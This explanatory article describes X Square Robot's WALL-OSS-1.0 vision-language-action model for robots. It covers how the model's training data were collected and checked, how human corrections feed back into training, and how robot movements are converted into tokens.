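# WALL-OSS-1.0, X Square Robot's vision-language-action model for robots

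## What X Square Robot released, and what such a model does

WALL-OSS-1.0 is an AI model for controlling robots. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up the cup", and outputs movements for a robot's arms and grippers. X Square Robot, a company in Shenzhen, China, released it on 23 November 2026, according to a short notice from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, *自变量发布新一代具身基础模型WALL-OSS-1.0* (2026).

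WALL-OSS-1.0 is the model, and WALL-API-1.0 is the application programming interface (API) through which researchers and companies can send it requests from their own software. The names are easy to confuse. 爱范儿's *自变量发布 WALL-API-1.0，主流榜单超越 Astra，扛起具身智能「预训练」的大旗* (2026), a launch-day article on a Chinese technology site, introduces WALL-API-1.0 as the company's first "embodied foundation model" and WALL-OSS-1.0 as the model behind it. ("Embodied" is the industry's word for AI that acts through a physical body.) Although "OSS" suggests open source, and earlier models in the series were open source, the company had not made version 1.0's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) available for download at launch, according to ITBear's *自变量发布WALL-OSS-1.0 具身模型落地物流分拣* (2026).

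ITBear's news report *自变量推出具身基础模型 从预训练阶段统一视觉语言动作* describes four variants besides the full model. Lite has 4 billion weights and Nano has 2 billion, and both are meant to be adapted and run with few resources. Gen can also learn from videos filmed from a person's point of view, which contain no exact record of the movements. AR generates movements as a series of codes, without a component that the full model needs for smooth motion.

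X Square Robot's main claim is that a robot running WALL-OSS-1.0 can carry out a task involving unfamiliar objects, surroundings and requests, even if nobody has demonstrated the task or trained the model on it. The claim appears in 中金在线's *自变量发布具身基础模型WALL-OSS-1.0* (2026), which reads like the company's own announcement. The company reports that its robots succeeded at 55.1% of such tasks, but ITBear noted at launch that no outside group had reproduced the figure.

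### From an instruction to a movement

WALL-OSS-1.0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Suppose a robot stands at a table with a cup on it, and someone types "pick up the cup". The model receives the sentence and pictures from the robot's cameras, converts both into numbers, and processes them together in one neural network. The word "cup" can therefore affect how the network processes the part of the image that shows the cup.

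The output is an action chunk, a short run of future movements that the model produces all at once. In symbols, at time *t* the model outputs

*A*ₜ = (*a*ₜ, *a*ₜ₊₁, …, *a*ₜ₊ₕ₋₁)

where *h* is the number of steps in the chunk and each *a* is a target for the robot at one step. For a single arm with a simple gripper, seven numbers are enough to describe a target: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the opening of the gripper. If a chunk had 50 steps and the robot went through 50 steps a second, the chunk would cover one second of movement. (These figures are only an illustration. Real systems differ in the length of the chunk and in the way they describe a target.)

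The motors then carry out the chunk, and the hand travels part of the way to the cup. The cameras take new pictures, the model outputs another chunk, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the air. This repetition lets the robot adjust to surprises. If a finger nudges the cup two centimeters to the left, the next pictures show its new position and the next chunk can aim there. Within a chunk, however, the robot moves based on old pictures. A longer chunk leaves more time to compute the next one, but the robot reacts later to changes.

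Many developers build a vision-language-action model from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text. In an example from 爱范儿, a VLM given a photograph of a table can identify a cup and its position to the left of a plate, but may have no usable information about where to touch the cup's wall, how hard to close the gripper or what to do after a failed grasp. The right movement also depends on whether the cup is full, what it is made of and what obstacles surround it. Much of this is hard to learn from pictures and descriptions.

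When X Square Robot's researchers presented the first WALL-OSS in *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they attributed the gap to mismatches in the type of data, in what the pretraining data cover and in the training objective. A VLM is trained to produce words, mostly about pictures unrelated to robots, whereas a robot needs precise positions for its own arm.

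Developers get that missing information from trajectories. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of positions and gripper states in one attempt at a task, such as lifting a cup. Trajectories do not carry over easily from one robot to another, because each is recorded on a particular robot body, or embodiment, with its own joints, grippers and cameras. The joint angles that bring a short arm's gripper to the cup would send a longer arm's gripper somewhere else. Developers therefore have to deal with these differences before they can pool recordings from many robots. The X Square Robot Team pooled over a million trajectories from more than 20 embodiments for Wall-OSS-0.5, the predecessor of WALL-OSS-1.0, according to the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026).

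### Why robots usually need new demonstrations

Developers usually train a VLA in two rounds. In pretraining, they first train the model on a large and varied body of data, without a particular task in mind. In fine-tuning, they then train it further on data from the task it will perform. For the cup, someone might record a hundred lifts in the kitchen where the robot will work and train the model on those recordings until it lifts the cup reliably.

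The result is often a robot that is good at that one job in that one place. According to ITBear, common complaints about this approach are that the models generalize weakly, are expensive to fine-tune, and must be adapted again when the setting changes. 爱范儿's *机器人运动会散场后，自变量给机器人建了一座虚拟训练场* (2026) notes that a movement that worked in training may fail even if someone only shifts the cup a little or leaves a cloth on the table.

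Demonstrations are also slow to make. In the usual method, teleoperation, a person steers a real robot through the task from a distance while a computer records the movement. X Square Robot (2026) called this expensive and slow in a June statement. The company had a reason to stress the point, since it was promoting its own cheaper recording system, but the difficulty is real. Developers of robot models need machines, operators and places for the robots to work, whereas developers of language models can draw on text and pictures from the internet.

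The time needed to record demonstrations matters most in homes. Yu reports in *NEWS WRAP* that Wang Qian, X Square Robot's founder, said a factory robot repeats one action 10,000 times, while a household robot has to perform 10,000 different ones. If each of those actions needed only one hour of demonstrations, one operator working 2,000 hours a year would take five years to record them. This estimate is rough, and many household actions overlap, but it shows why teaching robots task by task is unlikely to bring them into many ordinary homes.

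A model that works zero-shot, meaning without any demonstrations of a task or fine-tuning on it, would avoid most of this expense. The developer would still pay for a very large pretraining run, but only once, and each further task would require little more than a sentence describing it.

It has been hard to tell whether pretraining can deliver this, partly because of how developers test their models. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* observes that nearly all the evidence for pretrained VLAs comes from tests run after fine-tuning on the task. If a fine-tuned model lifts cups well, pretraining may have taught it to lift cups, or it may only have helped the model learn quickly from the fine-tuning demonstrations. Testing the pretrained model on a real robot before any fine-tuning separates these two explanations. The X Square Robot Team did this with Wall-OSS-0.5, on 17 real-world tasks according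 to Robotics & Automation News (2026), and the main claim for WALL-OSS-1.0 rests on the same kind of test.

The term "zero-shot" is somewhat imprecise, though, because people can disagree about what counts as the same task. If the pretraining data contain thousands of recordings of cups, one tester might call a new cup in a new kitchen a new task and another might call it a familiar one. According to ITBear, the company wants the model to perform directly with objects, tools, scenes and robot bodies it has never encountered. A success rate is stronger evidence that the model can do this when the test tasks differ more from the recordings.

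X Square Robot still fine-tunes the model, and for a parcel-sorting line it did so with about ten hours of data from the line. According to ITBear, the company's view is that general ability comes directly from pretraining and no longer begins with fine-tuning. This is a weaker and more plausible claim than saying that robots no longer need fine-tuning. A 55.1% success rate on new tasks would be remarkable for a robot that had not been taught them, but it is too low for a warehouse to rely on.

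### The company and its earlier models

X Square Robot was founded in December 2023 and is based in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Reportedly Files Confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Wang Qian is its founder and chief executive. The company builds its own robots, including a two-armed machine on wheels called the Quanta X1 Pro, and develops the models that run them.

X Square Robot has raised a lot of money for a company of its age. In January it announced a round of about $140 million, with investors including ByteDance and the venture capital firm HongShan (X Square Robot, 2026). In June it announced that four more rounds had brought its valuation to over $2.8 billion, and named Meituan, Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi as lead investors at different stages (X Square Robot, 2026). The valuation is the company's own figure, which the trade press also reported, for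 example in *Chinese robotics outfits AI2 Robotics and X Square Robots each secure funding* (Dotson, 2026). In August Gasgoo relayed reports that the company had confidentially applied to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The company had not publicly responded to the reports at the time.

WALL-OSS-1.0 follows several earlier models released in quick succession, most of which X Square Robot (2026) dates on its website. The first WALL-OSS came out on 8 September 2025 as the open-source version of an otherwise private model family. In April 2026 the company introduced WALL-B, a model for household robots that also predicts the physical results of an action before the robot carries it out. Wall-OSS-0.5, an open-source VLA with 4 billion weights, followed on 28 May, and WALL-WM came a day later. WALL-WM learns from physical events such as reaching and grasping, because X Square Robot considers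 predicting only the next fixed-length chunk of actions too limited. WALL-SS, released on 27 August, is a world model that generates video of what would probably happen if a robot made a given movement, so that developers can test a control model without a real robot.

WALL-OSS-1.0 is better understood as a larger and more developed version of an approach X Square Robot had already adopted than as a new approach. Yu reported that WALL-B trained on perception, language and action together from the outset, and Robotics & Automation News described Wall-OSS-0.5 as learning actions alongside language and images during pretraining. Press coverage of the launch contrasts WALL-OSS-1.0 with the common practice of training a VLM first and adding robot movements afterwards. That contrast holds for much of the field, but not for these two earlier models.

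### The two training stages

The company trains WALL-OSS-1.0 in two stages. The first is joint pretraining, which the company calls native pretraining. It uses vision, language and action data together from the start, because if action data is added later, the network has already formed much of its representation of the world.

Joint pretraining needs a common format because text comes in separate pieces, while movement is continuous. Language models work with tokens, small units of text that they predict one at a time. X Square Robot uses a component it calls X-Tokenizer to convert trajectories into tokens too. A recording of a hand lifting a cup becomes a short string of codes, and the model learns to predict those codes from the pictures and the words "pick up the cup", just as it learns to predict the next word of a sentence. X-Tokenizer converts recordings from different robots, and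 from people using handheld grippers, in the same way. ITBear describes a single shared network, the backbone, that learns from all of this data with the same objective.

In the second stage, the company adds an action expert, a part of the network that generates continuous movement. Codes are convenient for learning, but a robot hand closing around a cup has to follow a smooth, exact path. The action expert produces that path by flow matching, which starts with random noise and shifts it step by step toward a valid movement.

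When the robot is running, the backbone processes the pictures of the table and the instruction, and the action expert uses the result to generate the next action chunk. The model computes each new chunk while the arm is carrying out the previous one, so the hand does not have to stop halfway to the cup.

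## Where the training data comes from

Both training stages need recordings of hands and grippers moving real objects. X Square Robot trained WALL-OSS-1.0 on hundreds of thousands of hours of these recordings, covering ten million or more attempts, according to 爱范儿 and the company's announcement on 中金在线. Both figures are only orders of magnitude. If the total were 300,000 hours and 10 million attempts, an average attempt would last 108 seconds, a plausible length for clearing a few things off a table. The total does not include the data from the parcel line, which adds about ten hours.

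The company also counts dozens of types of tasks and settings and over a hundred types of objects. These must be broad categories, since the X Square Robot Team counted thousands of distinct tasks in its own recordings for the predecessor, Wall-OSS-0.5. Without a list of the tasks, outsiders cannot tell how closely the "new" tasks in the company's tests resemble those in training.

### The four sources

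The largest share of the data comes from universal manipulation interface (UMI) devices, which are handheld grippers with a camera. A person does ordinary work with one in a place such as a kitchen or an office, while the device records the hand's path, how far the gripper is open and the camera's images. Because no robot is involved, collectors can work almost anywhere. According to 爱范儿, the recordings also preserve the rhythm of human movement, changes in contact and how two hands work together.

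These recordings cost about one-twentieth as much as teleoperation, according to *XRZero-G0*, a paper by X Square Robot's own researchers (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026). The estimate includes equipment maintenance, platform development and labor, but the paper gives no breakdown. The recordings lack information about the robot that will later do the work, such as the delay in its motors and the friction in its joints. Many UMI devices, including the original, also have no touch sensors, so they do not record how hard the fingers press.

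Unlike UMI recordings, teleoperation data include the joint positions and camera images of a real robot, so they fit that robot without conversion. But teleoperation is slow and expensive, and it ties recording to the room where the robot stands, so developers tend to get many recordings from a few places. Operators who use one common method, moving a second arm that the robot copies, must constantly translate between their own arm and a machine with different joints. Those who use virtual reality controllers instead cannot feel what the robot is touching.

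Other laboratories have also published recordings, and these open datasets add robots and rooms that X Square Robot does not own. They are free to download but need cleaning, because laboratories record data differently. One may write an open gripper as 1 and another as 0, so a model trained on both would learn opposite gripper values for similar images. Launch coverage does not list the open datasets behind WALL-OSS-1.0. For Wall-OSS-0.5, the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* names ten, including DROID and BRIDGE v2, which together supplied about 40% of the trajectories in each pass through the data. The team converted them all to one convention, with the x-axis pointing forward, the y-axis left and the z-axis up, and larger gripper values always meaning a wider opening.

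Pooling also creates a problem of proportion, because a few tasks account for a large part of the recordings. For Wall-OSS-0.5, the team grouped the trajectories by source and task and gave each group a weight equal to the square root of its size:

*w*ᵢ = √*n*ᵢ

where *n*ᵢ is the number of trajectories in group *i*. Suppose one group contains a million trajectories and another contains 10,000. Sampling in proportion to size would show the model 100 examples from the large group for every one from the small group. With the square root, the ratio falls to 10 to 1. Rare tasks get more attention, though common ones still dominate. The team also capped the largest groups.

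The remaining source is takeover data, which records a robot failing and a person stepping in to correct it. The company has gathered tens of thousands of hours of it. Like teleoperation, collecting it requires a robot and an operator. The data also becomes less useful as the model changes, since a mistake that one version makes often may be rare in the next.

### How a robot can use a person's recording

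Since joint angles do not carry over from one body to another, a UMI device records where the gripper went and ignores how the arm got it there. Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024, and they described each movement relative to the current position of the gripper. Wall-OSS-0.5 does the same. If *T*ₜ stands for the gripper's position and orientation at time *t*, the movement over the next *k* steps is

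Δₖ = *T*ₜ⁻¹ *T*ₜ₊ₖ

This is the later pose relative to the earlier one. If a cup is ten centimeters in front of the gripper, the movement to reach it is "ten centimeters forward", regardless of the table's position or height.

The robot still needs joint angles, and a calculation known as inverse kinematics supplies them. Let *f*(*q*) be the gripper pose that results when the robot's joints have the angles *q*. For each recorded pose *T*, the software looks for angles that satisfy

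*f*(*q*) = *T*, with *q*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *q* ≤ *q*ₘₐₓ

where *q*ₘᵢₙ and *q*ₘₐₓ are the limits of the joints. Each robot gets its own angles this way, so arms of different lengths can use the same recording. Sometimes the software finds no suitable angles, for example because the person reached around a corner that the robot cannot reach around. That stretch is then useless for that robot.

A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so it sees the fingers and the cup from about the same angle on a handheld device as on a robot with the same gripper. A head camera's view is harder to match, because people lean, turn and differ in height.

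XRZero-G0, X Square Robot's version of a UMI system, addresses several of these problems in hardware. The company used it to collect part of the data for Wall-OSS-0.5, but launch coverage of WALL-OSS-1.0 mentions only handheld UMI devices. The collector wears a virtual reality headset and a backpack computer and holds two grippers with the headset's controllers fixed to them. The headset tracks the controllers, whereas many earlier devices estimated their position from camera images, and the estimate could drift in front of a blank wall or in a busy room. Wang and colleagues report errors of four millimeters or less, compared with about ten for the original UMI. They also matched the distance between the handheld grippers to the distance between the robot's arms and fitted their test robots with the same grippers that the collectors held.

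Their software then removes data a robot could not use. It discards badly blurred frames, which occur because people often move faster than robots. It also removes some of the frames in which nothing moves, and uses the inverse kinematics test to find movements that would exceed a joint's limits or make the arms collide. Finally, the researchers replay a random sample of the remaining recordings on a real robot, without letting it correct itself. They count a recording as valid if the robot completes the task. Up to 85% of the data passed.

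A robot can still fail with a recording that passes. 雷峰网's *具身智能的无本体数据，终于有了自己的「代表作」* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, lists four remaining differences between a person's device and a robot: joint structure, contact physics, image appearance and signal timing. It treats contact as the most damaging because a movement can look right and still fail. For example, a cup that stays put between the collector's rubber pads may slip out of the robot's harder ones.

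In September the company presented TwinDEX, a wearable device with a matching three-fingered robot hand. The two share joint axes, proportions, contact materials and outward appearance. Collectors wearing the device recorded data 5.3 times as fast as with teleoperation. A robot trained on a few hundred of these recordings, with no recordings from robots, carried out a chemistry procedure of 24 linked actions in one continuous take. This shows that the method can work on a delicate task, but a film of one successful run doesn't show how often it succeeds. Nothing in the launch coverage connects TwinDEX to WALL-OSS-1.0.

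### Mixing handheld and robot recordings

UMI recordings are cheap but lack information about the robot. Wang and colleagues tested how many robot recordings a developer needs to add to them, using the first WALL-OSS and two Physical Intelligence models, π0 and π0.5, on two different two-armed robots.

The researchers started with no robot recordings. On three simple tasks, grasping a grape, an eggplant and a banana, success rates rose as they increased the training data from 300 to 500 handheld recordings. WALL-OSS reached 75% on the eggplant and the banana. For a harder task, arranging flowers with two arms, they used up to 2,000 recordings. WALL-OSS succeeded 70% of the time with the robot at a height of 40 centimeters and 60% at 45 centimeters, a height not included in its training. The researchers attribute this tolerance for height changes to the collectors' movements, since a person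 who walks around and bends down records the scene from many heights.

The researchers then compared three training sets on five tasks. The last column of the table uses their estimate that a handheld recording costs one-twentieth as much as a robot recording.

| Training set | Robot recordings | Handheld recordings | Total | Cost, in robot recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
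| 1:1 mix | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 525 |
| 10:1 mix | 50 | 500 | 550 | 75 |

With the 1:1 mix, WALL-OSS put a flower into a vase in 75% of attempts, up from 50% with robot recordings only. The researchers describe the 10:1 mix as matching or coming close to the robot-only results across the five tasks. They highlight two tasks where the success rates were equal, folding a towel (87.5%) and picking up bananas (75%). They say the model learns the general shape of a task from the handheld recordings and then needs only a few robot recordings to adjust to a particular machine's motors and joints.

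The 10:1 result is more useful because that mix was almost the same size as the robot-only set, while the 1:1 mix was twice as large. The researchers did not train a model on 1,000 robot recordings, so some or all of the 1:1 mix's improvement may have come from the amount of data rather than its type. It is also unclear how much the 50 robot recordings contributed to the 10:1 result, since WALL-OSS had already reached 75% on the banana-grasping task with handheld recordings alone. If the two banana tasks were similar, the robot recordings added little there. The researchers do not report how many attempts the percentages are based on. With eight attempts, for instance, one extra success would raise the result by 12.5 percentage points.

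Wang and colleagues estimate that a 10:1 mix of handheld and robot recordings reduces acquisition costs from 500 units to 75, a factor of about 6.7. Their paper's summary says a mix such as this cuts costs by a factor of twenty, but that figure compares a single handheld recording with a single robot recording. The 50 robot recordings account for two-thirds of the remaining cost. Reducing it further would mean using fewer of them, and the researchers leave the minimum number to future work.

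Most of a twentyfold saving in cost would have to come from doing without the robots, because collectors with XRZero-G0 were only about twice as fast as operators moving a second arm. They finished simple tasks in 15 seconds rather than 35, and hard tasks in 70 seconds rather than 120.

All of these experiments used hundreds or thousands of recordings to teach individual tasks. WALL-OSS-1.0 learned from millions of recordings of many tasks, so the best ratio could be different. Still, the experiments make it understandable that the company let UMI recordings become the largest share.

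### Checks and labels

The WALL-OSS-1.0 dataset is too large for people to inspect by hand, so X Square Robot runs more than 20 automatic quality checks on it. According to 爱范儿, these include checks on whether a robot could perform the movement, whether the movement is smooth, whether the hand's pose changes continuously and whether the pictures are good enough. If the recorded hand jumps 30 centimeters between two frames, for example, the tracking probably failed, and a model should not learn to imitate the jump.

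The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* explains why even harmless-looking flaws in the data matter. If a person hesitates over a cup for two seconds before grasping it, the recording contains many nearly identical images in which the right action is to stay still, followed by a similar one in which the right action is to move. A model that learns from this recording may hesitate too. When the team removed these stationary frames, the trained robots paused less. The team also found recordings with swapped cameras and repaired them where possible.

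After the checks, the company labels each WALL-OSS-1.0 trajectory in words at four levels, from the whole task down to short stretches of movement. A one-minute recording of someone clearing a table might be labeled as shown here. The labels for the two upper levels follow 爱范儿's example, while the lower ones and the times are made up for illustration.

| Level | Label | Part of the recording |
|---|---|---|
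| Whole task | Clear the table | 0 to 60 seconds |
| Step | Pick up the cup | 0 to 8 seconds |
| Action | Grasp the cup by its side | 3 to 6 seconds |
| Movement | Close the right gripper | 5 to 6 seconds |

The rest of the recording is labeled the same way. "Pick up the cup" includes reaching for the cup and lifting it. The reach might consist of moving the right gripper forward 20 centimeters and then lowering it by five. Once the cup is in the sink, the next step might be "throw away the paper napkin", with its own actions and movements.

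Software cuts each recording into segments, describes the action in each one, and checks the description against the video. The check is important because a wrong label is worse than none. If the software labeled a segment "pick up the cup" when the hand was picking up a plate, the model would learn to connect the word "cup" with a plate.

The lower levels connect words directly to movements, and the upper levels show which movements belong together and in what order. A person at home will usually say only "clear the table" and let the robot decide whether to start with the cup or the napkin. Wall-OSS-0.5 also learned from instructions for whole tasks and single steps, and the four levels of WALL-OSS-1.0 extend that scheme to finer movements. The company also uses the same trajectory to train other skills, such as judging whether an action was correct.

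### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Ordinary demonstrations come from people who are good at the task, so collecting more of them may not teach a robot to recover from mistakes. A skilled collector clears a hundred tables without knocking over a cup, so the recordings do not show what to do with a cup on its side. A robot trained on them will eventually knock one over. It then faces a scene unlike anything in its training data, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong, and that movement leads to an even stranger scene.

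Researchers call these compounding errors. A rough calculation shows how quickly they can grow. Assume that a task has *T* steps and that a robot in a familiar situation makes a mistake at any given step with probability ε. If it never recovers from a mistake, an early one spoils almost the whole task and a late one spoils only the end. Adding up the possible losses gives an upper limit on the expected number of spoiled steps:

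ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

For *T* = 100 and ε = 1%, the limit is about 50 spoiled steps out of 100. If the robot could always recover within five steps, the limit would be ε × *T* × 5, or five steps. The damage grows with the square of the task's length in the pessimistic case, but only in proportion to the length with recovery.

The classic remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell published in 2011. They let the trained model act and asked an expert what the right action would have been in each situation it got into. They then added the answers to the training data and trained the model again. They repeated this process so that the model learned from the situations its own mistakes produced. Their analysis found the same contrast between quadratic and proportional growth, as long as the expert could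 recover from a single mistake without much loss.

X Square Robot's takeover loop adapts this idea to physical robots. As 爱范儿 and 中金在线 describe it, the loop works as follows:

1. A software agent assesses what the model can do and looks for tasks that it does badly. It might find, for example, that the robot clears cups reliably but often misses forks that lie flat on the table.
2. The agent assigns such a task to a robot, which tries it on its own.
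3. If the robot gets stuck or fails, a human operator takes control. The operator completes only the current step, such as picking up the fork, and then returns control to the model.
4. The system stores both the mistake and the correction, and the company uses them in later training.

The main difference from DAgger is that the expert steps in only after a failure instead of judging every situation. This saves a lot of labor, but mistakes that do not stop the robot may go uncorrected. The company also has to separate the failed attempt from the correction in each recording, because the model should imitate the correction and use the failed attempt only to recognize errors. If it imitated both, it would also learn to repeat mistakes such as missing the fork.

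The agent's choice of tasks may matter as much as the corrections. A model that already handles cups well learns little from another recording of an easy cup. A separate project suggests that this kind of targeting can work even without a robot. 中金在线's *不再盲采* (2026) describes SteerUMI, a system from the 启元研究院 (Qiyuan research institute). While people are still collecting data, a central computer identifies where a model is weak, and augmented reality displays guide them to record what is missing. With more than 50 handheld devices in use, the models averaged more than 90% task progress on five real tasks and came close to the results of DAgger on real robots.

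The launch reports for WALL-OSS-1.0 give the amount of takeover data but include no comparison between models trained with and without it. The case for the loop therefore depends on theory and similar projects, which make it likely that the data help, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

### More data or better data

X Square Robot tried to ease the shortage with simulated trajectories, which a computer can generate day and night, but the results were disappointing. In 雷峰网's *Astra 冲击下具身需要什么数据*, Gan Ruyi, who leads the company's work on algorithms, describes an internal comparison in which a model trained on 100,000 simulated trajectories performed about the same as one trained on 1,000 trajectories recorded on real robots. According to Gan, models easily adapt to the rules by which a simulator builds its scenes. For instance, if every simulated cup slid in exactly the same way, a model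 could come to depend on that.

In this comparison, one real trajectory was worth about 100 simulated ones. Simulation could still be worthwhile at that rate if a simulated trajectory cost less than a hundredth as much as a real one, but not if the model had already learned everything it could from the simulator. The article does not specify the tasks, scores or simulator, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. The company nevertheless acts on the finding by using simulation mostly after pretraining.

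Wang Hao, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, is also skeptical of collecting real recordings for sheer quantity. At a panel in Shenzhen on 29 November, Wang called the goal of collecting ten million hours, about 5,000 years of full-time work for one person, misguided and said that the people pursuing it do not understand models. Wang argued that robot data combine movement, force, touch and the state of the robot's body, so the number of hours is a poor measure of what they contain.

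Peng Xianming of SF Technology, the technology arm of a Chinese delivery company that works with X Square Robot, described a long demonstration by a leading foreign company in which robots sorted parcels quickly and steadily. The boxes were empty, had plain labels and had been placed neatly by someone, whereas parcels on a real sorting line come in all shapes, with labels stuck on haphazardly. A thousand hours of data from such a demonstration would prepare a robot poorly for work on a real line.

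The best evidence on the other side comes from Xiaomi, an investor in X Square Robot (Xiaomi, 2026). Xiaomi pretrained its model Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of UMI recordings made in more than 1,700 settings, including homes, businesses, factories and outdoor spaces. It found that the model's error on recordings it had not trained on fell steadily as the amount of data and the size of the model increased. Developers of language models found the same kind of pattern and spent enormous sums because of it. If this pattern holds for robots, collecting more data is a dependable way to improve them, even before anyone knows which recordings matter most.

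At the Shenzhen panel, Liang Xiaodan, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, expected far more data to become usable. Ordinary internet videos show many people handling objects, but software cannot yet extract their hand movements accurately enough. Once it can, Liang argued, these videos could also be used to train robots.

Xiaomi's result is stronger evidence than Wang Hao's remark because it comes from measurements at several sizes. But the error measures how far predicted movements differ from recorded ones, and a robot with a small average error can still slip at a critical moment and drop the cup. Xiaomi also did not rely on UMI recordings alone. After pretraining, it added more than 7,200 hours of its own robot data from real homes, along with open datasets and more carefully labeled UMI recordings.

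X Square Robot's practice is closer to Xiaomi's than Wang Hao's words suggest. WALL-OSS-1.0 has hundreds of thousands of hours of manipulation data, at least as much as Xiaomi used in pretraining and most likely more. Wang's objection makes most sense as a warning against adding recordings similar to those a model already has. A developer could test how much the choice of recordings matters by training two models on the same number of hours, one with randomly chosen recordings and the other with recordings chosen to address the model's weaknesses, and comparing them on the same robot.

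## Turning movement into tokens

A language model assigns every token on a fixed list a probability of coming next in a text, and training raises the probability of the token that does. Continuous movement has no such list, so an action tokenizer such as X-Tokenizer has to supply one. It can also convert tokens back into movement.

The tokenizer needs the same kind of input from every robot. Recording where the gripper goes instead of the joint angles takes care of arms of different lengths, but some robots have one arm and others have two arms and wheels. For all of them, Wall-OSS-0.5 uses 26 numbers per time step, according to the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*:

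2 × (3 + 6 + 1) + 3 + 1 + 2 = 26

Each of the two arms has three numbers for position, six for orientation and one for the gripper. The remaining six describe the velocity of a mobile base (three), the height of a lift (one) and the direction of the head (two). Orientation uses six numbers, though three angles would be enough, because the six change smoothly as the gripper turns. Angles can jump, since 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers.

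### Cutting each number into bins

The simplest tokenizer divides the range of each number into equal bins and uses the bin's index as the token. *VQ-VLA* (2025) recounts that Google's RT-1 and RT-2 used this method to make robot movements compatible with language models. If a hand can move one meter from left to right and that range is divided into 256 bins, each bin is about 3.9 millimeters wide. Replacing a position with the center of its bin then causes an error of at most two millimeters.

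Bins are accurate and need no training, but they produce long sequences because every number takes its own token at every step. At 50 steps a second, one second of movement takes 350 tokens for an arm described by seven numbers, and 1,300 for all 26 numbers.

Most of these tokens contain little information. If the hand moves 10 centimeters toward the cup in that second, it advances two millimeters per step, or about half a bin, so about half of the position tokens repeat the previous one. A model can predict many of them correctly by copying the last position, without using the picture of the cup. At higher control rates copying works even better, so the model learns less about the task from each token.

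### FAST, the tokenizer of the first WALL-OSS

FAST, which Karl Pertsch and colleagues introduced in 2025, shortens the sequence by describing the overall shape of a movement instead of listing each position. It starts with a frequency transform, the discrete cosine transform. For *N* positions *x*₀ to *x*ₙ₋₁ along one direction, the transform gives *N* new numbers:

*X*ₖ = *s*ₖ Σ *x*ⱼ cos(π*k*(*j* + ½)/*N*), summed over all positions *j*

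Here *s*ₖ is √(1/*N*) for *k* = 0 and √(2/*N*) otherwise. *X*₀ is proportional to the average position, and each later number measures how strongly the movement resembles a faster wave. Hands move smoothly, so the numbers for fast waves are usually close to zero.

If a hand is 0, 1, 2 and 3 centimeters along its path at four successive steps, the transform gives 3.00, −2.23, 0.00 and −0.16. Rounding these to whole numbers leaves 3, −2, 0 and 0, and reversing the transform gives positions of about 0.2, 1.0, 2.0 and 2.8 centimeters. The two nonzero numbers are enough to reproduce the path to within two millimeters. A longer chunk would leave many more zeros. FAST scales the numbers before rounding, which sets the precision.

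The last step is byte-pair encoding, a compression method used in language models that merges frequent combinations into single tokens, so a long run of zeros takes up very little space.

In the first stage of training, Zhai and colleagues trained the original WALL-OSS to predict FAST tokens so that it would gain a rough grasp of movement. They then replaced token prediction with flow matching. According to Hugging Face's *WALL-OSS* documentation, users can run that model in "fast" mode, which predicts tokens, or "diffusion" mode, which generates continuous movement.

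FAST's compression makes its tokens sensitive to small changes in the movement. A tiny change can alter one rounded number, and byte-pair encoding may then split the whole sequence differently. *X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured this by adding small random errors to recorded movements and counting the tokens that changed, appeared or disappeared. Doubling the size of the errors raised the count for FAST from 31% of the original number of tokens to 145%, but only from 45% to 60% for 256 bins.

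FAST tokens also have no connection to the purpose of a movement. Two reaches toward a cup can produce quite different tokens, and the method doesn't link either set of tokens to cups.

### Residual vector quantization

X Square Robot's later tokenizers learn their tokens from recordings. A neural network called the encoder summarizes a short stretch of movement as a vector, a list of numbers. In a step called vector quantization, the tokenizer compares this vector with a codebook, a stored list of typical vectors, and uses the number of the nearest entry as the token. With a single codebook, the tokenizer needs a separate entry for every movement it has to distinguish.

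Residual vector quantization solves this with several codebooks, each correcting the error left by the one before. Suppose the vector is just the number 0.37. The first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second contains −0.15, 0 and 0.15.

| Codebook | Number to code | Nearest entry | Total so far | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Second | −0.13 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

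The second codebook cuts the error from 0.13 to 0.02. Real codebooks do the same with long vectors. If *r*₀ is the encoder's vector and *e*_q is the entry in codebook *q* that is nearest to *r*_{q−1}, then

*r*_q = *r*_{q−1} − *e*_q

and the sum of the chosen entries approximates the original vector. A second network, the decoder, turns this sum back into movement.

Using several codebooks greatly reduces the number of vectors to store because their entries combine freely. Kang and colleagues use four codebooks with 2,048 entries each, which store only 8,192 vectors but can represent 2,048⁴ combinations, or about 17.6 trillion.

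### The tokenizer of Wall-OSS-0.5

For Wall-OSS-0.5, the X Square Robot Team replaced FAST with a Vision-Aligned RVQ (residual vector quantization) Action Tokenizer. The encoder and decoder both receive the robot's current state along with the movement. The early codebooks capture the rough motion and the later ones add fine corrections.

"Vision-aligned" means that the codes also depend on the content of the camera images. During training, the team pulled the vector for each movement toward the vector that a VLM produces from those images. Movements in similar situations, such as two different reaches for a cup, should therefore get similar codes. The team also trained the tokenizer to predict the visual features of the next frame, so that the codes would reflect the result of a movement, such as the cup being in the gripper. A third loss term suppresses jitter by comparing the original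 and reconstructed movements after a frequency transform. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* does not give the codebook sizes or the weights of these loss terms.

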